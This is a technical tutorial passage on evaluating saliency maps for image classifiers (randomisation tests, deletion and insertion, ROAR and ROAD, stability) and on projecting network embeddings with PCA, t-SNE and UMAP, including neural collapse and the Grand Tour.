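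Multiplying by the image causes this. Suppose a fifth of the image's pixels are white (1) and the rest are black (0), and we multiply it separately by two unrelated grids of random numbers from a normal distribution with mean zero. The two signed products have a correlation of zero, but their absolute values have a correlation of about 0.58 because both are zero at every black pixel.

Convolution can also produce edges in a saliency map, even without training. Adebayo and colleagues showed this for a network with one 3-by-3 filter, a ReLU and a sum. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine nearby filter positions are active. That pattern is constant across a uniform area, so the gradient is too, but the pattern changes at an edge, which makes the edge visible in the map.

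### A changed map can still be a bad one

The weight test checks whether a saliency map depends on the network's weights, but it is easy to pass. A program that printed a new grid of random numbers every time would pass, since no two of its maps would match. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) therefore treats the test as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should satisfy.

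People soon began to use the similarity scores to rank methods, though, and there the random numbers become a real problem. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, examined SSIM, a common measure of how alike two pictures are. For two matching patches $A$ and $B$, one factor in its formula is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2},$$

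where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the patches, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. If the variances are equal and the constant is negligible, this factor is simply the correlation. Noise has a correlation near zero, which is almost the best possible score when the aim is to look different. Gradient maps of deep networks are noisy, so part of their success on the test may come from the noise.

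The choice of measure also affects how similar the maps appear. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports a higher ordinary (Pearson) correlation than rank correlation for one set of maps compared before and after randomisation.

Binder and colleagues also question whether a map should change completely. If the lower layers do not respond to the smooth surface of a lake, random weights in the layers above cannot make the network respond to it, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank before and after randomization. Strong activations also tend to stay important. For example, a neuron with random weights might receive two equally large groups of activations, one ten times as strong as the other. If the stronger group pushes the neuron up, the chance that the weaker group pushes it up at least as much is only about 3%.

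Many networks also have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. When the team randomised one late layer of such a network, the logits before and after were still clearly correlated. A faithful map should then stay similar too, so a researcher should check that the logits have changed before treating an unchanged map as unfaithful.

Binder and colleagues checked the weight test's ranking of methods against an occlusion test on 1,000 ImageNet images. They blurred the 30 highest-scoring patches of each image and measured how far the class score fell. Guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation, which had done badly on the weight test, clearly beat plain gradients, input times gradient and integrated gradients. Several members of the team had helped invent layer-wise relevance propagation. Two of the inventors of integrated gradients likewise defended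 their own method in a 2018 reply, which pointed out that it passes the weight test if the signs are kept. Binder and colleagues advise using the weight test only as a yes-or-no check and never to rank methods that pass.

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) raise a different objection, that even a good method would give similar maps for a trained and an untrained network if both respond to the same part of the image. This may happen with MNIST, where each image contains only a digit. To remove this overlap, they designed tasks in which part of the image is irrelevant to the label. In one, each image contained two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but both photographs for an untrained one. Plain gradients behaved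 the same way, so both methods pass on these tasks.

Yona and Greenfeld demonstrate this with only example maps and two methods, but that is enough to show that one failed test does not prove a method insensitive to the network. Guided backpropagation has failed one test, passed another and outperformed competing methods on a third. One explanation that fits all three results is that it mostly recovers the outlines of whatever strongly activates the network. In an ordinary photograph, those outlines usually belong to the relevant object, so the map ranks regions well. But it reveals little that is specific to one set of weights, so it would be a poor choice for finding out why one network mistakes maples for oaks.

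Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, propose two fixes to the test. One uses repeated sampling to reduce the effect of noise on the score. The other measures how much more complex the map becomes once every weight is random, instead of comparing maps. A map of pure noise is already as complex as it can be, so it should no longer pass. An earlier version of the work, *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2023), reports that both variants made the test more reliable.

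### Deletion and insertion

Scrambled networks have no practical use outside of testing. Deletion and insertion tests instead change the image and leave the trained network as it is.

For deletion, the researcher sorts the patches of an image from the highest saliency score to the lowest, removes them in that order, and records the probability of the class after each step. If the map is faithful, the probability should fall quickly. Insertion starts from an empty or blurred image and restores the patches in the same order, so the probability should rise quickly. The usual summary is the area under the curve. With $m$ equal steps and probabilities $p_0, \dots, p_m$, it is

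$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{p_{k-1} + p_k}{2}.$$

Here is an invented image with four patches:

| Patches removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score first | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| Lowest score first | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.70 |

An area of 0.30 means little by itself, since a less confident network would have a smaller area for any map. The researcher needs a control, usually the same procedure with the patches in random order. The researcher should test both orders on the same images, so that they can subtract one area from the other for each image and compute a confidence interval for the average difference.

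A map that beats the random order has ranked patches that affect the output near the top. But the test uses only the order of the scores. Scores of 10, 3, 2 and 1 give the same curve as scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1, so the test can't show whether the first patch matters five times as much as the third. The random order is also easy to beat. Photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, so a fixed blob in the centre of every image would probably beat it too. That blob, or a map from a different image, is a more demanding control.

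A saliency map can score highly without making sense to people. The scattered pixels that Carter and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 would do extremely well on the insertion test, because they made up only a twentieth of the image but were enough to make the network fully confident.

### Holes in the picture

As with occlusion, whatever replaces a removed patch can itself affect the output. If the probability falls when a black square replaces the patch, a deletion curve cannot show whether the network lost evidence it was using or responded unpredictably to an image unlike its training photographs, none of which had a black square.

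In ROAR (remove and retrain), which Hooker and colleagues proposed, the researcher removes the highest-ranked pixels, say the top 30%, from every training and test image and trains a new network on the altered images, so that missing pixels are familiar to it when it is tested. If its accuracy falls much further than after random removal, the highest-ranked pixels carried information about the classes. By this standard, several well-known methods did little better than random rankings, as Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) recount in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*.

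Retraining takes computing time, and it also produces a different network from the one the map explains. If the original network recognised faces by the left eye alone, a faithful map would mark the left eye, but a network retrained on images without left eyes would learn to use the right eye and lose no accuracy. The map would then fail the test even though it was correct. ROAR therefore measures which pixels are informative in the data more than which pixels the original network used.

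The shape of the blanked area can also reveal the class. If a map of a handwritten 1 marks the digit and the researcher blanks those pixels, this leaves a hole in the shape of a 1, which a retrained network can learn to recognize.

ROAD (remove and debias) tests the original network without retraining it. It replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which blurs the outline of the hole and keeps the image closer to ordinary photographs. The result still depends on how well the infilling works. A large gap filled from its edges becomes a smooth patch of a kind that few photographs contain.

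### Seven methods on breast scans

Poolpol and colleagues measured how much the replacement matters. Their vision transformer classified MRI scans of single breasts as no lesion, benign or malignant, and was right on 57% of the 116 test scans. They compared seven saliency methods: attention rollout, Grad-CAM, HiResCAM, the attention weights of the last layer alone, and three methods that combine attention weights with the gradient for a class (Grad-SAM, GMAR and gradient attention rollout).

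The team removed patches in four ways. Black and white masking used values far below and far above anything in the test scans. A third option was the darkest value in each scan. Attention masking takes the patch out of the transformer's attention calculation, so nothing has to replace it. These are the areas under the deletion curve for four of the five methods that use a class gradient (lower is better):

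| Ranking | Black | White | Darkest value | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black masking, Grad-CAM scores barely better than a random ranking, and their 95% intervals overlap (0.338 to 0.356 for Grad-CAM, 0.348 to 0.363 for random). With attention masking the gap is much larger, because the random ranking's score rises from 0.355 to 0.512 while Grad-CAM's hardly changes. Black patches seem to have ruined the prediction wherever they fell, so the order of masking made little difference.

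The black column supports this reading. If a three-class network gave every scan the same output, its confidence averaged over the classes would be exactly one third. The scores under black masking all lie between 0.346 and 0.358, which suggests that the output became nearly constant after the first few patches.

The paper attributes the methods' seemingly random performance to fixed replacement values in general. But in its own results, white masking, which is just as unnatural as black, still separated Grad-CAM from chance (0.332 against 0.409), while black masking hid the difference. Nobody could have predicted this from first principles, so it is worth trying more than one replacement.

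GMAR, which is missing from the table, matched the random ranking under black masking. Its score under attention masking is 0.412 in one part of the paper and about 0.445 in another, but both are better than the random ranking's score.

Which method does best also depends on the test. Gradient attention rollout had the lowest deletion area over the first 30% of patches, 0.110 against 0.117 for Grad-CAM, but Grad-CAM did better at insertion, scoring 0.637 against 0.621. The intervals overlap in both tests, so neither difference is conclusive. Grad-SAM clearly beat the random ranking at deletion, but at insertion it scored 0.525 against 0.505, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

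Comparing methods is also unfair if some use the class, as Grad-CAM does, and others, such as attention rollout, do not. Poolpol and colleagues therefore averaged each gradient method's maps over all three classes, using absolute gradients. Much of Grad-CAM's advantage turned out to come from using the class. With averaging, its deletion area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, worse than attention rollout's 0.413 and no longer clearly better than random.

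These results come from one network of modest accuracy on one task, so the ranking of the methods may not hold for other networks. The evidence for the effect of the masking is stronger, because the network, the scans and the maps were the same in every column.

### When the sharper map is worse

Readers tend to prefer compact, tidy maps. Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition*, found a case where that preference would have misled them. Their network recognises 38 hand signs. Maps from Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM that weights positions unequally, fitted tightly around the fingers, while Grad-CAM's maps covered the whole hand and a little beyond. The team tested both on 200 images, using a blurred copy of each image as the replacement:

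| Ranking | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.211 | 0.605 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.110 | 0.774 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.081 | 0.888 |

Both methods beat the random order, and the blurrier maps did better on both measures. Ahmed and Syfullah explain that the network gathers evidence from the whole hand, so a map of the fingers alone leaves out some of that evidence. Covering the palm while leaving the fingers visible would test this explanation.

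They also make a less convincing comparison. When they multiplied each image by its map, so that only the highlighted part remained visible, the network's confidence fell by an average of 97% with Grad-CAM++ and 54% with Grad-CAM. A compact map leaves less of the picture visible, so it would tend to cause a larger drop even if it had found the most important pixels. Deletion and insertion are better evidence because they compare the maps after removing or restoring equal numbers of pixels.

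Grad-CAM also passed a weight randomisation test here. When the team randomised the last stage of the network and its classifier, the maps became almost uniform. But a map that passes such tests may still not explain a mistake. In five misclassified images, the maps for the true and predicted signs both fell on the same hand. Some of these signs differ by the position of one finger, and each cell of the map covered a square 16 pixels wide, which may be too coarse to show that difference.

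### Small changes to the input

If two images look identical and the network gives them the same output, most people expect the same explanation. *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Arrighi, Belloni and colleagues, 2026) calls this property continuity and pairs it with contrastivity, which requires the explanation to change when the output changes considerably. Several teams have shown that saliency maps can lack continuity badly. Poolpol and colleagues cite two teams that altered maps by making changes to the image that were too small to see, and Adebayo and colleagues cite earlier attacks by Ghorbani and colleagues and by Kindermans and colleagues.

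A function that outputs the larger of its two inputs, like the max-pooling layers in many image networks, shows how this can happen. When the input changes from (0.50, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.50), the output stays at 0.50.

| Method | Scores at (0.50, 0.49) | Scores at (0.49, 0.50) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zero | 0.50, 0 | 0, 0.50 |
| SmoothGrad, noise of 0.1 | 0.53, 0.47 | 0.47, 0.53 |
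| SHAP, baseline of zero | 0.255, 0.245 | 0.245, 0.255 |

The gradient and integrated gradients maps both reverse completely. Both are correct, because only the first input affects the output at the first point, and only the second input does at the second point. An unstable map can therefore faithfully describe an unstable gradient, and the mistake is to read it as describing more than one exact point. SmoothGrad and SHAP hardly change because both take other inputs into account.

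Bhusal and colleagues derive a limit on the change for a simple network $f(x) = H(w^\top x)$ with one smooth function $H$. If the input moves from $x$ to $x'$, the gradient map $\phi$ changes by at most

$$\lVert \phi(x') - \phi(x) \rVert \le \sup_z |H''(z)| \; \lVert w \rVert^2 \; \lVert x' - x \rVert.$$

The second derivative $H''$ measures how sharply the function bends. Where the function curves gently, a small change in the input changes the saliency map only slightly. At a corner, such as where the other input becomes the larger one, there is no limit on how fast the map can change.

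One response is to train smoother networks. Adversarial training made maps more stable when Bhusal and colleagues added random noise to the images, but it worsened relative output stability, which compares the change in the map with the change in the logits (lower is better). With gradient maps, adversarial training raised this score from 2.33 to 2.55 on CIFAR-10 and from 11.03 to 13.12 on clothing pictures. Adding a layer that blurs the network's internal feature maps lowered the scores to 2.54 and 11.77, still above those for ordinary training. So whether the maps are stable depends on whether one holds the image or the output nearly constant.

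Stability alone is not evidence that a saliency map is faithful. An edge detector's output also barely changes under faint noise, even though it doesn't depend on the network. Someone who controls the input can choose what the map shows without changing the prediction, which could mislead an inspector who relies on the maps to approve a system.

### When methods disagree

When two methods give different maps of the same prediction, as they often did in Sarpong and Commey's comparison, deletion scores may not show which map is more faithful. In the breast MRI study, with attention masking, Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout had the same deletion area, yet their maps of scans without a lesion looked noticeably different.

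Two saliency maps can disagree even when both are right. Suppose a network predicts "bicycle" only when the image contains both a wheel and handlebars. One map ranks the wheel first and the handlebars second, and another reverses them. Removing either part destroys the prediction, and restoring the prediction requires both parts, so the two maps have identical deletion and insertion curves. Further tests of the network won't settle the order, because the two parts are equally necessary.

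Agreement between saliency maps can be just as uninformative. Adebayo and colleagues note that one form of layer-wise relevance propagation and one form of DeepLIFT are equivalent to input times gradient for a ReLU network with no bias terms and a baseline of zero. Three matching maps from these methods therefore count as one piece of evidence. An occlusion map is a better second check because it does not use gradients.

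Arrighi and colleagues do not count disagreement between saliency maps from different networks as a fault, because separately trained networks often learn different features from the same data. The maps may differ because the networks do.

### A minimum routine

These steps take an afternoon for most image classifiers:

1. Choose the output, the baseline and the treatment of signs before looking at any maps, and keep them the same throughout.
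2. Randomise all the weights and recompute the maps for about twenty images. Confirm that the logits changed, then compare signed values as well as absolute ones. If the maps stay the same, do not use the method to explain what this network learned. Do not rank the methods that pass.
3. Run deletion and insertion on at least 100 held-out images with two different replacements, such as a blurred copy and the average colour. For a transformer, use attention masking as one of them. Compare each map with a random order and with a central blob, and report the average difference per image with its interval. If the random order does almost as well as every map under one replacement, suspect the replacement first.
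4. Add noise too faint to change the prediction and recompute the maps. If the highlighted region moves, describe only the parts that stay, or switch to a method that averages over nearby images.
5. For the image in question, alter the highlighted region, then alter a region of the same size that the map ranked low. The output should change much more the first time.

A researcher without access to the weights has to skip step 2. This matters little for occlusion and RISE, because they calculate every score from the network's outputs. Their main risk comes from what replaces the hidden pixels, so it is worth trying a third replacement in step 3.

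## Projecting embeddings onto a plane

Even a faithful saliency map describes only one prediction. An embedding plot places the same image among many others. A researcher can then see whether a maple that the network took for an oak lies among the oaks, between the two classes, or in a group of maples that all fail together. Making the plot means flattening vectors of perhaps 2,048 numbers onto a page, which can't preserve all the distances between them. PCA, t-SNE and UMAP each preserve something different. (Papers on these methods often call the flat picture an embedding too.)

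### From images to coloured dots

Most plots use the last hidden layer, just before the logits. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, write the network's decision as a linear rule applied to $h(x)$, the embedding of image $x$ at this layer:

$$\text{predicted class} = \arg\max_c \left(w_c^\top h(x) + b_c\right)$$

The network chooses a class using only $h(x)$, so two images with the same embedding at this layer always get the same answer. Embeddings from earlier layers show how the network arrives at this one. In *Visualizing Neural Networks with the Grand Tour*, Li, Zhao and Scheidegger (2020) traced a classifier of clothing pictures backwards through its layers and found that sandals, sneakers and ankle boots had separated from the other classes as early as layer 5.

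The researcher runs held-out images through the network and saves the chosen layer's activations, one row per image. Each row should include the image's file name, true label, predicted label and any metadata, such as the camera or hospital it came from, so that anyone can trace an unusual point in the plot back to its image. In a convolutional layer, averaging each feature map gives a shorter vector but discards information about where in the image a pattern appeared.

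The next step is to choose a measure of distance, usually Euclidean distance. Cosine distance is an alternative that compares only the directions of two vectors. Doubling an embedding doubles every $w_c^\top h$, which leaves the predicted class unchanged if the biases are zero but usually makes the network more confident. Euclidean distance therefore reflects some differences in confidence that cosine distance leaves out. If every vector is first scaled to length one, both measures give each point the same nearest neighbours.

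Many researchers then use PCA to reduce each vector to about 50 numbers before projecting it onto the plane with t-SNE or UMAP. The reduction removes some noise and speeds up the projection.

The last step is colouring the dots. When they are coloured by true label, errors tend to stand out as dots that differ in colour from their neighbours. Colouring by predicted label shows which region the network assigns to each class, but at the last hidden layer the plot nearly always looks tidy, because the predicted label is a simple function of the embedding. Colouring by metadata can reveal groups that aren't recorded in the labels. For the collapsed-lung network, the researcher could colour the X-rays by whether they show a chest drain.

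### PCA

Principal components analysis finds the direction in which the embeddings vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. These directions are the eigenvectors of the embeddings' covariance matrix, and each eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ is the variance along one of them. A PCA plot uses the first two directions as its axes, so the share of the variance it shows is

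$$\frac{\lambda_1 + \lambda_2}{\sum_k \lambda_k}.$$

If the variances are 6, 3, 2 and 1, the plot shows 9 out of 12, or 75% of the total variance. It also preserves 75% of the average squared distance between two embeddings. A PCA projection can bring two points closer together but never move them further apart. Dots that are far apart therefore represent embeddings at least that far apart, but embeddings whose dots overlap may differ greatly in directions that the plot leaves out.

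*Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025), a review of projection methods, reports shares between 5.8% and 49.1% for four data sets. The share was lowest for human genotypes, where some people overlapped with other groups on the first two components but separated from them on the third.

If the data are reduced before plotting, the percentage of variance given for the plot may refer to the reduced data rather than the original. In the review's example of mouse brain cells, reducing 3,000 gene measurements to 50 components kept 62.6% of the variance. The first two components account for 49.1% of that retained variance, so the plot shows only about 31% of the original. A caption should state which total the percentage refers to.

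### t-SNE step by step

Instead of preserving variance, t-SNE tries to keep each point's nearest neighbours close to it. It starts by turning distances into probabilities. For embeddings $x_i$ and $x_j$, the probability that point $i$ would pick point $j$ as its neighbour is

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp\left(-\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2\right)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp\left(-\lVert x_i - x_k\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2\right)}.$$

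Suppose a point has three neighbours at squared distances of 1, 4 and 9, and $\sigma_i = 1$:

| Squared distance | Weight (numerator) | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.607 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.135 | 0.18 |
| 9 | 0.011 | 0.01 |

The nearest neighbour gets most of the probability, and the third gets almost none although it is only three times as far away.

The user does not set $\sigma_i$ directly, but chooses a perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours that count:

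$$\text{perplexity} = 2^{H_i}, \qquad H_i = -\sum_j p_{j|i} \log_2 p_{j|i}$$

In the example, the entropy $H_i$ is 0.79 and the perplexity is about 1.7, so the point effectively has fewer than two neighbours. Raising $\sigma_i$ to 2 changes the probabilities to 0.49, 0.33 and 0.18, and increases the perplexity to 2.8. The software searches for the $\sigma_i$ that gives each point the requested perplexity, usually 30. Points in crowded regions get a small $\sigma_i$ and isolated points a large one, which evens out differences in density.

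Point $i$ may be a likely neighbour of $j$ without the reverse being true. As Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, set out, t-SNE averages the two probabilities and divides by the number of points $n$:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{p_{j|i} + p_{i|j}}{2n}$$

The dots in the plane, $y_i$ and $y_j$, have similarities of their own, which come from a different curve:

$$q_{ij} = \frac{w_{ij}}{Z}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + \lVert y_i - y_j\rVert^2}, \qquad Z = \sum_{k \neq l} w_{kl}$$

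This curve has a heavy tail, meaning it falls slowly as distance grows. To match the weights in the table, the three neighbours would have to lie at distances of about 0.8, 2.5 and 9.4 in the plane, compared with 1, 2 and 3 originally. (The real calculation also divides by $Z$, so these numbers only illustrate the effect.) A plane has much less room than a space of 2,048 dimensions, and the heavy tail lets moderately distant points move outwards so that they don't all crowd together.

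The algorithm then moves the dots to reduce the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of similarities:

$$\text{KL} = \sum_{i \neq j} p_{ij} \log \frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

Separating true neighbours adds a lot to the total. A pair with $p = 0.1$ and $q = 0.01$ adds 0.23, whereas a pair with $p = 0.01$ and $q = 0.1$ subtracts 0.023. (Single terms can be negative, but the sum cannot.) Placing points that are not neighbours side by side increases the total only indirectly, because all the $q_{ij}$ must add up to one.

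Written as forces, the gradient for one dot has two parts. In Böhm, Berens and Kobak's *Attraction-Repulsion Spectrum in Neighbor Embeddings* (2020), it is, up to a constant factor,

$$\frac{\partial\, \text{KL}}{\partial y_i} \sim \sum_j n p_{ij} w_{ij} (y_i - y_j) - \frac{n}{Z}\sum_j w_{ij}^2 (y_i - y_j).$$

Each step moves the dot against this gradient. The first sum pulls it towards its neighbours, and the second pushes it away from every other dot. By default, software multiplies the attraction by 12 for the first 250 steps. This trick, called early exaggeration, lets similar points gather before repulsion spreads them out.

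### UMAP and the balance of forces

UMAP starts by linking each point to its nearest neighbours, 15 by default, and giving each link a weight $v_{ij}$. It then arranges the dots to reduce a different loss, which, without its constant terms, is approximately

$$-\sum_{i,j} v_{ij} \log w_{ij} - \sum_{i,j} \log(1 - w_{ij}).$$

The first sum produces the same kind of attraction as in t-SNE, and the second produces repulsion. Calculating the repulsion between all pairs would take a long time, so for each attraction UMAP picks five random points and applies only their repulsion.

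UMAP's clusters are usually smaller than those of t-SNE, with more white space between them. Böhm and colleagues traced this difference to the random sampling, which makes repulsion much weaker than the formula implies, rather than to the loss function and basis in topology that popular explanations credit. When they sampled more points, the clusters spread out, but when they also weakened each push to compensate, the picture stayed the same. Without sampling, they had to multiply the repulsion by about 0.0001 to get the usual UMAP picture of the full MNIST set.

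They then varied the balance in t-SNE by keeping the exaggeration factor above 1 throughout. A factor of about 4 produced pictures much like UMAP's. On MNIST, it also made two groups of similar-looking digits, 4/7/9 and 3/5/8, easier to see, but preserved less local detail. The share of each point's 15 nearest neighbours that remained among its nearest neighbours in the picture fell from 0.34 in standard t-SNE to 0.12 at a factor of 4, and to 0.06 at 30.

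Weak attraction can hide how groups are connected. In a simulation, the same team placed 20 groups of points in a row, with few links between neighboring groups. Standard t-SNE showed 20 separate clusters but lost their order. With an exaggeration factor of 30, the row was visible but the groups almost disappeared. The team used a random start without early exaggeration, which probably made standard t-SNE lose more of the order than it normally would. Still, the simulation shows that the same data can look like separate types or a gradual progression, depending on the method.

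### What the settings change

A higher perplexity or neighbour count links each point to more distant neighbours. In data on developing brain tissue, Böhm and colleagues found that using many more neighbours made the progression over time clearer in methods with strong attraction between neighbours. The exact weights given to the neighbours matter less. On MNIST, giving equal weight to the 15 nearest neighbours produced almost the same t-SNE picture as the default perplexity of 30.

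The size of the smallest class limits the choice of perplexity. In a class of ten images, each image has only nine others from its own class, so at a perplexity of 30 it must also have neighbours in other classes. The class may then look mixed even if its embeddings form a tight group.

In both t-SNE and UMAP, the final arrangement of the dots can depend on where they start. One common t-SNE program starts from a PCA plot, and UMAP starts from a layout based on its graph of neighbours. Böhm and colleagues saw no qualitative difference when they started UMAP from PCA instead. Both layouts already reflect the data, so this result does not extend to random starting positions.

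**Random seed.** With a random start, the seed determines every point's starting position. In UMAP, it also determines which points repel each other at each step. Li and colleagues found that t-SNE and UMAP gave quite different pictures of a digit classifier after epochs 30, 31 and 32, although the network had begun to stabilise. They attribute this partly to sensitivity to the starting conditions. The embeddings also changed slightly between epochs, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the seed. Projecting the same embeddings with five different seeds shows that effect separately and takes little extra work.

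**Sample size.** UMAP's effective repulsion falls as the number of points, $n$, grows. Böhm and colleagues measured it on samples of 10,000 to 70,000 digit images and found it almost exactly proportional to $1/n$, so the largest sample had about a seventh of the repulsion of the smallest. Two UMAP plots of the same network can therefore look different just because one contains more images. Plots meant for comparison should use equal numbers of images.

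These measurements come mostly from pixels and cell data, not from the hidden layers of classifiers. The same formulas apply to any vectors, but the size of each effect may differ in hidden layers.

### Six methods on four data sets

The review grew out of a 2024 seminar, and its 21 authors include Leland McInnes, one of UMAP's inventors. They compared six methods using two main measures. Local quality is the share of each point's 10 nearest neighbours that remain among its 10 nearest in the picture, and global quality is the correlation between the original distances and those in the picture. Multidimensional scaling (MDS), which tries to preserve all distances at once, joins the three more familiar methods here:

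| Data | Measure | PCA | MDS | t-SNE | UMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse brain cells | Local | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| | Global | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Lab-grown brain tissue | Local | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| | Global | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Human genotypes | Local | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| | Global | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Encyclopaedia paragraphs | Local | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
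| | Global | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.23 |

t-SNE always preserved neighbours best, but even at its highest score it lost more than half of the 10 nearest neighbours. That is still far better than chance, which would give a score of about 0.0004 for the mouse cells. PCA or MDS always preserved overall distances best. The other two methods, Laplacian eigenmaps and PHATE, are designed for gradual change. On the brain tissue, where cells develop over four months, they preserved overall distances slightly better than t-SNE and UMAP.

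None of the four data sets consists of embeddings from a trained image classifier, so the scores indicate the trade-off between methods but do not predict the results for a particular network.

De Bodt and colleagues also give 20 recommendations, based on their own experience. Before projecting, a researcher should decide whether small clusters, large groups or gradual changes matter most, and choose the method, distance measure and number of PCA components accordingly. They advise trying several methods and varying settings with a clear meaning, such as perplexity, while usually leaving technical settings at their defaults. Strange shapes are worth checking because they may come from a mistake, such as a long thin cluster that appears when someone accidentally includes the sample number as a feature.

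Both axes of an embedding plot need the same scale, since stretching one distorts distances. Plots from t-SNE and UMAP should have no tick marks, because their distances have no units and the gaps between clusters don't reliably reflect the gaps in the original space. Drawing the points as small, semi-transparent dots in random order keeps one class from covering another. Researchers should report the software version, the settings they used and the others they tried, and include some of the alternative plots in a supplement.

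Clustering or classification should use the high-dimensional vectors, because the projection may have created some of the groups in the plot. A pattern in the plot is only a hypothesis and needs an independent test.

### Why each class forms a cluster

A plot of a classifier's last hidden layer often shows one neat cluster per class. This looks like an achievement, but ordinary training tends to produce it anyway. Papyan and colleagues trained 480 networks of three types on seven image data sets, and continued long after the networks had classified almost every training image correctly. They found four changes, which they call neural collapse:

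1. The embeddings of each class move towards their average, so the variation within the class shrinks towards zero.
2. The class averages become equally far from the overall average and equally far from one another.
3. The weights $w_c$ of the final linear rule line up with the class averages.
4. The network ends up choosing the class whose average is nearest to the embedding.

With $C$ classes, the cosine of the angle between any two class averages, measured from the overall average, approaches $-1/(C-1)$. Three classes form a triangle with angles of 120 degrees at its centre, which fits on a page. Ten classes would have angles of about 96 degrees, but ten points cannot all be equally far apart on a plane. After a complete collapse, all pairs of clusters would be the same distance apart, so a t-SNE plot that places the cat cluster next to the dog cluster would not show that those two classes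 are closer than any others.

PCA can't resolve this either. With classes of equal size, the variance would be spread evenly over $C - 1$ directions, so the first two components would show $2/(C-1)$ of it, or 22% for ten classes and 2% for a hundred.

Training favours this arrangement because the loss keeps falling after the network stops making mistakes on the training data. The network can still raise the correct logit further above the others, but weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, limits how far it can do this by scaling up its weights alone. *Neural collapse with unconstrained features* (2020) studies a simplified model in which the embeddings can take any values, and finds collapse there too. According to *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026), later proofs show that collapse is the best possible solution of such a model under weight decay and either of two common loss functions.

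The simplified model contains no images, so shuffling the labels would not change its solution. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, likewise state the conjecture for every training set with at least two different labels, if the network is large enough. A network that had memorised random labels could therefore produce a plot in which its training images form tight, well-separated clusters.

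Hui and colleagues measured collapse as the variation within classes divided by the variation between them:

$$\frac{\text{average of } \lVert h(x) - \mu_{y} \rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert \mu_c - \mu \rVert^2}$$

Here $\mu_y$ is the average embedding of the image's own class and $\mu$ is the average of all the class averages. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the ratio approached zero on the training images but not on the test images. The same gap appeared in five data sets and several types of network. In some cases, even the embeddings of the training images did not collapse completely. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) adds that collapse is gradual and that its signs appear before the training error reaches zero.

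Larger training sets made the test clusters tighter but the training clusters looser. Tight held-out clusters may therefore partly indicate how well a network handles new images. *Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* (2025) proves that, for certain well-separated data, collapse on the training images can occur with a test error close to zero. But accuracy on held-out images measures performance on new images more directly than a plot does.

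Collapse can also hide subtypes. Hui and colleagues trained a network to separate animals from objects, using eight of the CIFAR-10 classes, and saved copies at different stages. They then continued training each copy to recognise all eight classes. The copies that had collapsed most reached the lowest accuracy. If the last hidden layer puts all maples in nearly the same place, a plot of it may not separate green ones from autumn ones.

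An earlier layer may keep that difference. In a small test with 1,000 handwritten digits and three hidden layers, the last hidden layer collapsed first and most, and the first layer collapsed least. Hui and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, but plotting two or three layers side by side takes little effort. A subtype that forms its own group in a middle layer but not in the last one is worth checking against the error rates.

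### The Grand Tour

A PCA plot shows a single fixed view of the embeddings. The Grand Tour instead shows an animation of many. It slowly rotates the cloud of points in its original space and at each moment draws the first two coordinates. If $R_t$ is the rotation at time $t$, a point $x$ appears at

$$y(t) = (R_t x)_{1,2}.$$

Every frame is a linear projection, so a point halfway between two others always appears halfway between them on screen. Unlike in t-SNE and UMAP, the position of a dot doesn't depend on the rest of the data.

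Li and colleagues applied this to the ten probabilities that a classifier gives each image. An image classified with complete certainty lies at one of ten corners, and an image whose probability is split evenly between sandal and sneaker lies midway between those two corners. The user can drag the corners to look at particular classes.

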